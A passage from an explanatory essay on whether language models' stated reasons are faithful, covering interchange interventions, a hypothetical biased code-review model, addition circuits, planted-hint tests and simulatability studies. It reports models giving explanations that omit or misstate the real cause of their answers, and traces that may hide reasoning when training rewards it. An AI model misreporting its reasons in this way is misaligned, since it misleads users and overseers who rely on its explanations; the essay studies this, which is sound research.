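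If the hand explains the stockings result too, then "position" was only a rough description of the cause, and the experimenters were also partly wrong. That would not make the shoppers right, since they did not mention their hands either. The criticism does not undermine the broader finding that people can give a sincere and plausible reason while missing a real influence. But the experiments were chosen to expose this mistake, so it is harder to tell from them how often people make it.

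### Useful explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg, who define faithfulness as realists do, warn against judging it by whether an explanation helps users. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to show what influenced a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what had influenced the model.

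An instrumentalist does not have to call those highlights true. Users are helped by how the highlights look, but the implied claim that the highlighted words mattered would be false if deleting them left the answer unchanged. The example counts against a cruder view, that any explanation is good enough if it improves people's decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for one task, such as judging whether film reviews are favourable, but not for another, such as answering questions. It might also work for one group of similar inputs and fail on others. Jacovi and Goldberg leave other researchers to develop the exact measure.

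### Swapping a value between two runs

*Causal abstraction* offers such a measure. It treats a stated reason as a small causal model and checks whether the network behaves internally as that model requires. For "because it has no tests", the causal model has two variables, which are whether tests are missing and the verdict. Its only rule is that the verdict is "reject" if tests are missing and "accept" otherwise.

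The researcher then *maps* the variable "tests are missing" to some part of the network, such as a group of activations in one layer. She runs the network on an untested change, which it rejects, and on a tested change, which it accepts. She copies that part's value from the tested run into the untested run and lets the rest of the network compute the verdict. Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. The input still has no tests, but the part that is supposed to register this now has the value it takes when tests are present. If the stated reason and the mapping are both right, the verdict should change to "accept". Copying the value the other way should turn an acceptance into a rejection, and copying it between two untested changes should leave the verdict unchanged.

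Two hypothetical tiny reviewers have the same two internal units. The test unit is on when a change has no tests, and the length unit is on when a change is short. The test-checker rejects a change when its test unit is on, and the length-checker rejects a change when its length unit is on. Both explain a rejection by saying "because it has no tests".

In this team's ordinary work, untested changes are short and tested ones are long. Both reviewers reject every ordinary untested change, and both accept it once the programmer adds tests, since the tests also make it longer. To tell the reviewers apart, the researcher adds two unusual changes, a long one without tests and a short one with tests. Each of the four changes can then receive a value from any of the other three, which gives 12 swaps. The table shows how often the verdict after a swap was the one the stated reason implies.

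| Reviewer | Part mapped to "tests are missing" | Two ordinary changes (2 swaps) | All four changes (12 swaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-checker | Test unit | 2 | 12 |
| Length-checker | Test unit | 0 | 6 |
| Length-checker | Length unit | 2 | 6 |

The test-checker passes every time. In the length-checker, a probe could read the right information from the test unit, but swapping the unit's value does nothing because the verdict doesn't depend on it. Mapping "tests are missing" to the length unit instead gets every swap right on the two ordinary changes, but only half right on all four, which is no better than chance. An interchange test can therefore mislead as badly as an input edit if the inputs never separate the stated cause from other possible causes.

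The method has the advantage of changing one internal value at a time. Adding tests to a file also changes its length, but swapping the test unit's value leaves the length unit unchanged. The method can also check a longer causal route. If the model's stated reason for rejecting the change were that missing tests made the code risky, risk would become another variable, matched to its own part of the network and tested with its own swaps. This would help to expose the reviewer that drifts into hostility, since its verdict would not depend on any estimate of risk. The method only checks whether the network follows a proposed route. It does not determine which routes count as acting for a reason, the question Davidson despaired of answering.

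Real networks are messier than these reviewers. Barez and colleagues suggest swapping or removing the activations tied to each step of a reasoning trace, but warn that this can change other meanings unintentionally. They also describe the "Hydra effect", in which one route to an answer takes over when researchers block another. If a swap leaves the verdict unchanged, the swapped part may still have played a role in the original run, because a backup route may have restored the verdict.

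### How closely the words must match

A stated reason has to match the network only in the variables it mentions. "Because it has no tests" doesn't specify which layer registers the missing tests, or how. A trace with ten steps can be wrong in more ways, because it includes ten intermediate results and implies an order among them.

Even a short reason can be true at one level of detail and misleading at another. Suppose the review model determines whether tests are missing by checking for file names that contain the word "test". This works on nearly every change, and the interchange test would find a part of the network that plays the role of "tests are missing". But if a programmer puts her tests in a file called "checks", the model rejects her work. It seems too harsh to say that the model never responded to missing tests, since the file names almost always indicate whether tests are missing.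 Still, someone who wants to repair the model needs to know that it relies on file names. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, one could say that the stated reason is faithful for changes with conventional file names and unfaithful for the rest.

A realist should also ask for a mapping that is simple compared with the task and that works on changes nobody used in finding it. Without these limits, someone could construct a mapping even for Block's lookup machine, which, if adapted to review code, would store a separate entry for every possible change. They could list every entry for an untested change and call that list the part that registers missing tests. Swapping values according to the list would produce the right verdicts, but the person who compiled it would have done all the recognising, as Block's programmers did. There is no agreed line between a simple mapping and a contrived one, so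 some borderline reasons will have no clear verdict.

Davidson holds that events we describe as beliefs and desires are also physical events, that strict laws cover them only under physical descriptions, and that no strict laws connect the psychological descriptions with the physical ones. On this view, a reason could cause an action even if nobody could find a distinct component corresponding to it. The interchange test is therefore stricter than his argument justifies. Passing it is good evidence that a stated reason is true, but a network that spreads the computation across many components might fail it and still have rejected the change because tests were missing.

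### Whether leaving something out makes a reason false

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be *sound*, following proper standards of reasoning. They must be *causally relevant*, so a step does not belong if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. And the trace must be *complete*, disclosing all the relevant causes. In one of their examples, a prompt about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres includes the false hint that the sides add up to 32. A model may copy 32 into its working in place of 30 and never mention the hint.

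Requiring sound reasoning goes beyond realism. If a model reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately, its account of why it answered as it did is still true, as Othello's could have been. Completeness is harder to assess. Barez and colleagues worry that people treat traces as explanations without checking them. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that about a quarter both used traces to build their systems or datasets and presented them as a way to make models interpretable. They propose *causal validation*, which can mean altering steps in the trace, training a second model to distinguish traces that cause the answer from those that don't, or intervening on activations.

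In *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thinks that critics expect too much of a model's chain of thought (CoT). A difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors. People are unaware of some of them and would need far too many words to list the rest, and nobody expects their explanations to include everything. nostalgebraist asks why we would expect otherwise from language models.

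The essay also objects to a common way of measuring faithfulness, which is to test whether the final answer depends on anything except the trace. A model might work out an easy answer at once and then report that working accurately, so the trace would be true even though the answer didn't depend on it. Conversely, an answer might depend entirely on a trace that carried a hidden message, while the visible argument played no part. This objection seems right, and it doesn't conflict with causal validation as such. Barez and colleagues distinguish a *causal* trace, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, and regard a causal trace that omits things as an improvement on a decorative one. They dispute how far anyone may rely on a trace before checking it. The essay recommends starting from good faith, though it predicts that traces will mislead when training rewards a model for hiding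 its reasoning.

The comparison with people shows that omitting causes is normal, but an omission can still mislead. Strictly, "because it has no tests" means that missing tests were a cause, not that they were the only one. If the model weighed missing tests together with the programmer's inexperience, and would have accepted the change had either been absent, the stated reason is true but partial. If inexperience alone produced the rejection, the stated reason is false and the omission hides the real cause. An interchange test can separate these cases by keeping whatever registers inexperience fixed, swapping the value for missing tests, and checking whether the verdict changes. In the triangle example, the model's working presents 32 as the result of an addition that actually gives 30, so it gives a false cause as well as omitting the true one.

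A formal account of reasons supports treating a partial reason as a real one. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention roughly as follows: an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

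Agents often act for several reasons at once. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and no one of these benefits would have been enough. Ward and colleagues therefore count as intended the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed to her either way, would make keeping her money just as good as giving it. That set excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive. If Alice says only that she wanted to help people, her stated reason is true but leaves out the other two, whereas it would be false to say that she wanted the newsletter.

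These reasons are outcomes that an agent aims at, whereas missing tests are a fact about the change. The corresponding aim for the review model would be to keep untested code out of the program. If another safeguard were certain to block such code anyway, a reviewer with only that aim would have no reason to reject it. Ward and colleagues give two definitions of intention, one based on the agent's own model of the world and the other on its behaviour alone. They prove that the definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, which roughly means that it keeps choosing the best action when its circumstances change, and it must adapt its behaviour only to do better by its own goals. For such an agent, behaviour would be enough to establish its reasons. A reviewer that kept rejecting untested code out of habit would not meet those conditions, so its behaviour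 alone could not show what it had been aiming at.

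## Where a predictive reason and a causal reason come apart

An instrumentalist and a realist can agree about everything they saw a model do and still disagree about whether its stated reason is true. Much of their dispute is about which changes the reason must still predict the model's verdicts under. A reason can predict verdicts well in ordinary use but fail to when someone edits an input. It can also keep predicting them after every input edit but stop when someone alters the model itself.

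### Three ranges

Anyone who believes the reason "because it has no tests" will expect a particular verdict on each code change. The reason's accuracy in *ordinary use* is the share of changes in the model's normal work that get the expected verdict. Measuring it requires only observing the verdicts and counting how many match.

To measure accuracy on *edited inputs*, a researcher edits the code changes, perhaps by adding tests or renaming a file, and runs the model again. Accuracy is the share of edited versions that get the verdict the stated reason implies. It depends heavily on which edits she chooses.

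Accuracy under *changes inside the model* is the share of internal changes after which the model does what the reason implies. To measure it, she leaves the input alone and alters the activations or the weights. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes this precise by treating a network's computation as a causal model. An intervention replaces the value an internal variable would have had with a new one. Retraining is less targeted, since it alters many weights at once.

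As with causal abstraction, the reason implies something about internal changes only once someone has matched its words to parts of the network. The verdict should then change with the state that represents missing tests. If missing tests are meant to be the whole reason, altering a state that represents something else, such as who wrote the code, should not change the verdict.

### Right about 950 changes in 1,000

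Suppose the review model receives 1,000 changes, half from outsiders and half from the company's staff. Outsiders rarely write tests and staff usually do. The model rejects every change from an outsider and accepts every change from staff, but its stated reason for each rejection is that the change has no tests.

| Author | Tests | Changes | Model's verdict | Verdict that "no tests" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
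| Outsider | Missing | 475 | Reject | Reject |
| Outsider | Present | 25 | Reject | Accept |
| Staff | Missing | 25 | Accept | Reject |
| Staff | Present | 475 | Accept | Accept |

The stated reason predicts the correct verdict on the outsiders' untested changes and the staff's tested ones. These make up 950 of the 1,000 changes, so its accuracy in ordinary use is 95%. It also passes Dennett's compression test, because the rule and a record of its 50 exceptions take fewer than 300 bits, while the full list of verdicts takes 1,000.

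Now a researcher adds tests to the 475 rejected changes that lack them. The stated reason implies that all 475 verdicts will flip. None does, because outsiders still wrote the changes, so the reason's accuracy on these edits is zero. She then goes back to the original 475 changes and adds a harmless comment to each. The reason implies that no verdict will flip, and none does. Pooling the two sets of edits gives an accuracy of 50%, and she could push the figure as close to 100% as she liked by adding more harmless comments.

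Even in the ordinary record, the stated reason is wrong about every change for which tests and authorship predict different verdicts. Only 50 of the 1,000 changes are like this, because outsiders seldom write tests, so the errors have little effect on the average accuracy. When the researcher adds tests to outsiders' changes, such cases become common.

An instrumentalist can reject the stated reason here without looking inside the model, as long as she cares whether the reason predicts the effect of edits. She probably does, since an outsider who reads "because it has no tests" is likely to write some.

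### Two reviewers that no input separates

Suppose the company now hides the authors' names from the model, along with every other clue to who wrote a change except whether it has tests. Two different reviewers could then reject exactly the changes without tests. A test-checker rejects a change directly because it lacks tests. An *author-guesser* infers from the missing tests that an outsider wrote the change, and rejects it because of a bias against outsiders.

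For both reviewers, "because it has no tests" predicts all 1,000 verdicts. It also predicts the result of every edit, since adding tests always turns a rejection into an acceptance and removing them always does the reverse. The two reviewers give the same verdict on every input, because the tests are the only part of the input that affects either reviewer's verdict.

Missing tests do cause the author-guesser's rejections, so its stated reason is not plainly false. But the model uses them only as a clue to who wrote the code. A programmer who reads the reason will suppose that the missing tests themselves count against her code, when the model rejected it because of its guess about her.

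Retraining can make the reviewers give different verdicts. The team could show each reviewer the same change twice, once under a staff member's name and once under an outsider's, and train it to give both versions the verdict it gives the staff member. Suppose this stops the author-guesser from rejecting changes because it thinks an outsider wrote them, and the company then hides the names again. The test-checker still rejects the 500 untested changes, but the author-guesser now accepts all 1,000. Whether a change has tests therefore predicts only 500 of the author-guesser's verdicts correctly, no better than tossing a coin. This result isn't guaranteed, because training might instead teach the author-guesser to check for tests directly. But someone who knew only how the reviewers had responded to inputs could not have forecast that retraining might make their verdicts differ.

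### Predicting and intervening

The philosopher James Woodward defends an *interventionist* account of causation in *Causation and Manipulability*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but moving the needle would not cause a storm. Missing tests predicted rejections in the same way while the model could see authors' names. Authorship led to both, and adding tests did not change the model's decisions.

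An intervention changes a supposed cause in the "right way" if it meets four conditions. It alone must set the cause's value. It must not affect the outcome by another route, as a drug trial does when taking a pill is enough to make patients feel better. It must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. Finally, it must not depend on anything that affects the outcome separately. If a researcher added tests only to changes from staff, she would find that tested changes got accepted, but only because staff wrote them.

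A few equations show how this applies to the two reviewers. Let *T* be 1 when tests are missing, *O* be 1 when the model internally registers an outsider, and *R* be 1 when it rejects the change. Suppose that the test-checker also registers a probable outsider but makes no use of this. Then:

- Author-guesser: *O* = *T* and *R* = *O*
- Test-checker: *O* = *T* and *R* = *T*

On any given input, all three variables have the same values in both reviewers, so reading them with a probe would reveal no difference. Setting *O* to 0 on an untested change would reveal one, because the author-guesser would then accept the change and the test-checker would still reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pair of equation systems, which fit the same correlations but predict different results from an intervention. On an interventionist account, whichever system correctly predicts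 the results of interventions represents the causal facts.

The instrumentalist and the realist can agree when a stated reason, with its words matched to internal states, predicts what the model does under every intervention, including internal ones. On Woodward's account, the reason's causal claim is then true, so a realist who holds that account should accept the reason. An instrumentalist who requires prediction over the same range will accept it too. They may still disagree about why it is true, but they will accept and reject the same reasons. Both would reject the stated reason of a reviewer built like Block's lookup machine, which gives the right output for every input but has no settable internal state that represents missing tests.

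A realist wants to know what caused a particular rejection, so the interventions have to apply to that run, with its other inputs unchanged. They also have to include combinations of changes, because a backup route could still produce the rejection after a single change. The two readings converge on what would make a reason true, but any actual test will cover only a sample of the interventions, because nobody could try them all.

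It also depends on interventionism, which has rivals. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys six families of accounts and finds that none can fully reduce causation to something else. The choice between them affects a reason like "no tests", which cites an absence. Interventionists can say that a gardener's failure to water a plant caused its death, since watering it would have made a difference. Some rival theories require a physical process that carries energy or another conserved quantity from cause to effect, so they don't count the failure to water as a cause. A realist who holds such a theory could still say that the internal state registering the missing tests caused the rejection. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, also leaves open whether underlying laws and mechanisms might give a better account of what some causal claims mean.

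Even for those who accept interventionism, the convergence does not reduce realism to prediction. Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms, so identifying one requires knowing that it affects the outcome only through the variable it changes. An instrumentalist who adopts the widest range therefore relies on causal facts about the model's internals, which a strict instrumentalist hoped to do without.

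### Carrying the one

The same gap appeared in a real model when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and then claimed to have carried the one. Researchers at Anthropic traced how the model got its answer by approximating its computation with many features that people can interpret, and estimating how those features affect one another.

The researchers found two main routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, going from "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, looking up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95. The researchers found the same features behind the 95 in the conversation where the model went on to describe carrying. They suggest that the model learned to do sums in one way and to explain them in another, and that it learned the explanations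 by imitating those in its training data.

The schoolbook account predicts the model's totals for small sums well in ordinary use. It also works for edited inputs, since changing a digit changes the schoolbook total and the model's total alike. But it misdescribes the computation inside the model. In schoolbook addition, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

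That answer alone does not refute the schoolbook account, because if the 6 had become a 9, carrying would also give 98 (9 and 9 make 18). Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 produced 91, where the same reasoning would suggest 92, but the researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. A more decisive test would copy in the result for the ones column from 31 + 52, where 1 and 2 make 3. A model that carried would then have nothing to carry and would answer 83, while one that combined a last digit with an estimate near 92 would answer 93.

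The two procedures should also produce different mistakes. Someone adding by hand can forget any carry, so they have more chances to make a mistake on sums with more carries. Singh and Strouse, in *Tokenization counts* (2024), found no clear relationship between a language model's accuracy and the number of carries. On one class of sums, the model always got the fourth digit wrong. They take such a regular error as a sign that the model uses some algorithm, though evidently not the one taught in schools.

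Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose a more specific explanation for some errors, which is that models look only one column ahead when they add. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the hundreds digit before the tens and units. The next column determines whether to carry unless its digits add up to 9, in which case the carry depends on the column after that and the model has to guess. In the paper's example, 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit is 4 only because of the carry from the units.

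Mistral and Gemma-2 models had trouble in exactly these cases, including sums that needed no carry and would have been easy with schoolbook addition. The overall scores are weaker evidence. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking one column ahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a column sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the figure should be about 95%. Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral scored 94% and Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%. The larger Gemma model may exceed 95% because it tends to carry in ambiguous cases.

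Newer models make mistakes that look more like the ones children make at school. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits. Most errors were of two kinds. Some answers looked as if one number had slipped sideways under the other. In others, the model carried when the digits in a column made 9 or failed to carry when they made 10. Together, these made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% by GPT-5.

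These errors are confined to borderline columns, as one would expect if the model estimates whether a carry is due. They are hard to explain as ordinary slips in schoolbook addition, because a pupil who forgets to carry should forget as often when a column makes 15 as when it makes 10. Bie and colleagues find that the errors roughly fit a rule in which the model has the same chance *p* of going wrong at each borderline column. The probability of no such error in a sum with *n* borderline columns is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 2%, the model would avoid these errors about 74% of the time in sums with 15 borderline columns.

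GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into groups of three and leaves a shorter group at the end of other numbers. Carrying the one would not explain this pattern. These errors come from different models than Claude 3.5 Haiku and from much longer sums, so they cannot confirm how Haiku adds. But they do show that an explanation that predicts a model's correct answers may be of little help in predicting its errors.

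"I carried the one" may be closer to the truth for other models. Baeumel and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on 347 + 482, which needs a carry, and copied the activations that handle the tens column into its run on 347 + 231, which does not. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of a 6 rose by 48.8. So the model has something that works like a carry, although it reaches only one column. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found that a few components in a model's middle layers control carrying, each for carries of a different length. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that information about a sum appears in an orderly sequence through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and presents this as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than recalling memorised patterns.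 Researchers still disagree about how far such models follow an algorithm and how far they combine rough heuristics. Two models could therefore give the same total and the same explanation, even though the explanation is roughly true of only one of them.

### Who needs the widest range

An instrumentalist can accept all this and reply that people rarely need to predict what happens when someone alters a model's internals. A programmer can add tests to her code, but she cannot reset the review model's activations. If a reason correctly predicts the model's behavior in ordinary use and under any edit she might make, it gives her all the information she can act on. A fuller account also has drawbacks. *Mechanistic?* (2024) remarks that complete explanations of complex causal systems would be burdensome and counterproductive. And if the company retrains its reviewer, the instrumentalist can repeat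 the edits on the new version and revise the reason if its predictions are wrong.

The realist replies that every round of training changes a model's internals, even when nobody sets out to intervene on them. Repeating the edits afterwards will show whether a reason no longer predicts the model's behaviour, but a team choosing between ways of retraining wants to know beforehand what each will do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that mechanistic explanations reveal ways to control a system that descriptions of its behaviour do not.

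New settings can have a similar effect without retraining. If the company stopped hiding authors' names, the original author-guesser would no longer have to infer authorship from missing tests. It would go back to rejecting all 500 changes from outsiders, including the 25 with tests, and it would accept the 25 untested ones from staff. The test-checker's verdicts would stay the same. An instrumentalist could rightly call this another kind of edited input, but she could not have tried it while the names were hidden. She would have seen the risk if she had looked at how the "outsider" state affected the verdict.

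How much the difference between a predictive and a causal reason matters depends on whether anyone will retrain the model or move it to a new setting, and on how much harm a wrong forecast would do. A stated reason may therefore have to meet a lower standard for monitoring a model whose job won't change than for repairing it. An engineer who wanted to improve Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition and took its explanation at face value would start by looking for the step that carries the one. The traced computation in Haiku does not contain that step. She would find something like it in Gemma-2-9B, and could try to make it work across more than one column.

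## Testing a stated reason by changing the input

Anyone who can prompt a model can test its stated reasons with *input edits*. For example, if a model says it rejected a code change because it lacked tests, a user can add tests and resubmit it. Some researchers plant a known influence in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Others measure how much a stated reason helps an observer predict the model's answers to different prompts.

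### Planted hints

A researcher can test a model's stated reason by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B only when the hint is there, the hint changed the answer. The researcher then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the professor. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that models almost never acknowledged the hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on models that write a reasoning trace.

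*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models. Some prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with the user's own opinion as the hint. Others were exam questions with hints like the professor's. When a hint had clearly changed the answer, the researchers asked the model why it gave that answer. Qwen3-8B named the hint in 1% of the forum cases and 9% of the exam cases. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B named it in none of the forum cases and 38% of the exam cases.

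Counting how often a model mentions the hint is not enough, because a model that always cited the hint would get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included an equal number of cases in which removing the hint made little difference. They also asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, why the Qwen models had answered as they did. On the forum posts, it gave the user's opinion as the reason every time, so it was right in exactly half the cases.

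Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because they yield evidence only when a model follows the hint. If hints sway 300 of a model's 1,000 answers but only three of its successor's, the number of explanations a researcher can check falls from 300 to three. The successor's other 997 explanations correctly omit the hint. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote the report Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits it has no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

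A planted hint is only one kind of influence, and a model might learn to acknowledge hints without becoming more open about anything else. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions.

### Predicting the model's other answers

*Simulatability* is how well an observer, either a person or another model, can use a model's stated reason to predict its answers to edited inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, using a language model to write the edited inputs.

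Mayne and colleagues argue that edited inputs should stay close to the original. In their example, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. This explanation gives an observer little help in predicting whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, since that depends on the weight it assigns to the bill.

High accuracy does not show that the explanation helped, because the observer might have guessed just as well from the model's first answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the observer predict each new answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They then calculate a *normalised gain*:

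normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a programmer sees one of the review model's rejections and predicts the model's verdicts on 100 edited versions of the code. She gets 70 right. After reading the model's explanation, "because it has no tests", she gets 80 right. The normalised gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33, which means the explanation reduced her errors by a third. A gain of 1 would mean she predicted every verdict correctly, and a negative gain would mean the explanation made her predictions worse. The gain measures only the net change, so the explanation might have corrected 15 of her predictions and spoiled five others.

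Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Their seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Most prompts described a person from one of these datasets and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person had heart disease.

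For each of these people, the researchers found another in the same dataset who differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the impossible cases that can arise when a program changes one feature at a time, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The researchers built the moral dilemmas separately, by changing how many of each kind of character were at risk. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and used five language models as observers, four of which were also among the 18.

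Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest normalised gain, and Gemma 3 4B, also a small model, had the highest, ahead of GPT-5.2 (34.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%). The gain rose with size across the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones.

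The average gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, every Gemma model's explanations made prediction worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. A developer who relied on that model's overall average would expect its explanations to help with moral questions too.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* when all five observers read it and then predict the wrong answer. Across the ten models for which they give figures, the rate ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (the smallest Qwen model). GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7%, and its reversal in the car dilemma was one of these cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in that dilemma. The label may sometimes be too harsh, because it applies even if all five observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

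These failures do not look like attempts to hide prejudice, at least in the income data. Misleading explanations there were more common when two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to put into words how they use the features most relevant to the task.

### How much depends on the observer

An explanation's measured value depends partly on who reads it. The five observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues tended to overestimate how often a model would change its answer. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. So some of the gain came from correcting this bias. An explanation could correct it just by making the first answer sound well founded, whether or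 not it described how the model reached that answer.

Better observers also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of about 23%, while Qwen3-32B started at 65.0% and had a normalised gain of about 34%. An instrumentalist who calls a stated reason useful should therefore specify which observers it helps.

A gain of 100% was impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and estimated that even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer could gain only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

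The researchers also compared the Qwen models' explanations with their reasoning traces, which were about five times as long and helped the observers less. An instrumentalist would therefore consider the explanation the better statement of the model's reasons, even if the trace did more to produce the answer. A realist could accept that the explanation is easier to use and still think the trace is closer to the truth.

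People may benefit much less from these explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge. Hong and Roth edited the questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a key word or adding a relevant fact. GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Accuracy fell slightly on one kind of edited question and did not change on another.

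People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. A person who feels far surer but is right only slightly more often may check a model's work less than she should.

Hong and Roth also used language models as observers. A weaker model improved by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one by about 15. These observers could respond that they had too little information to infer an answer, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from model observers are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much people would improve.

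The participants' notes suggest that people did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and had more trouble when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not covered. Persuasive details in some explanations also misled people. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous.

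### Asking the model to reverse its own answer

A model can also propose an input edit itself. If it says it rejected a code change for lack of tests, someone can ask it for the smallest edit that would make it accept the code, and then submit the edited version. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model judged whether a film review was favourable, edited the review to change its judgement, and then judged the edited version. The researchers ran a similar test on whether one sentence followed from another.

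With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that reversed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that human annotators marked as relevant.

In one version of the experiment, the model had to name the main reasons for its answer before editing the text. Its edits were then smaller and closer to what the annotators had marked, but they reversed its answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that the prompt led models to choose words that look like evidence rather than the words that had driven the answer. Anyone judging these explanations by how plausible they sounded would have preferred the less accurate ones.

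A reversal does not prove that the model knew its original reason. The review model could get its code accepted by adding tests or by replacing the whole change with a spelling correction. Kalyvas and colleagues found that most edits stayed close to the original text, which makes such replacements unlikely. But even a small edit can add a new reason for the opposite answer without removing the old one.

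### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Predicting yes-or-no answers about patients is a long way from explaining why a chatbot did something strange. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find and explain such behaviour. Most of its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. CHIVE works in four steps:

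1. It runs the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. That model then acts as an investigator. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

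In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called *randomNum(max, min)*. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number. With 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9.

The investigator renamed the two parameters *a* and *b* without changing the arithmetic, and Gemma then made the mistake in one of 30 responses. With the names *upper* and *lower* it was wrong about 57% of the time, and with *range* and *offset* about 20%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. When a comment explained what *max* and *min* really did, Gemma was still wrong about 73% of the time. The investigator concluded that Gemma had relied on names that suggest the ends of a range, although it had worked through the arithmetic correctly.

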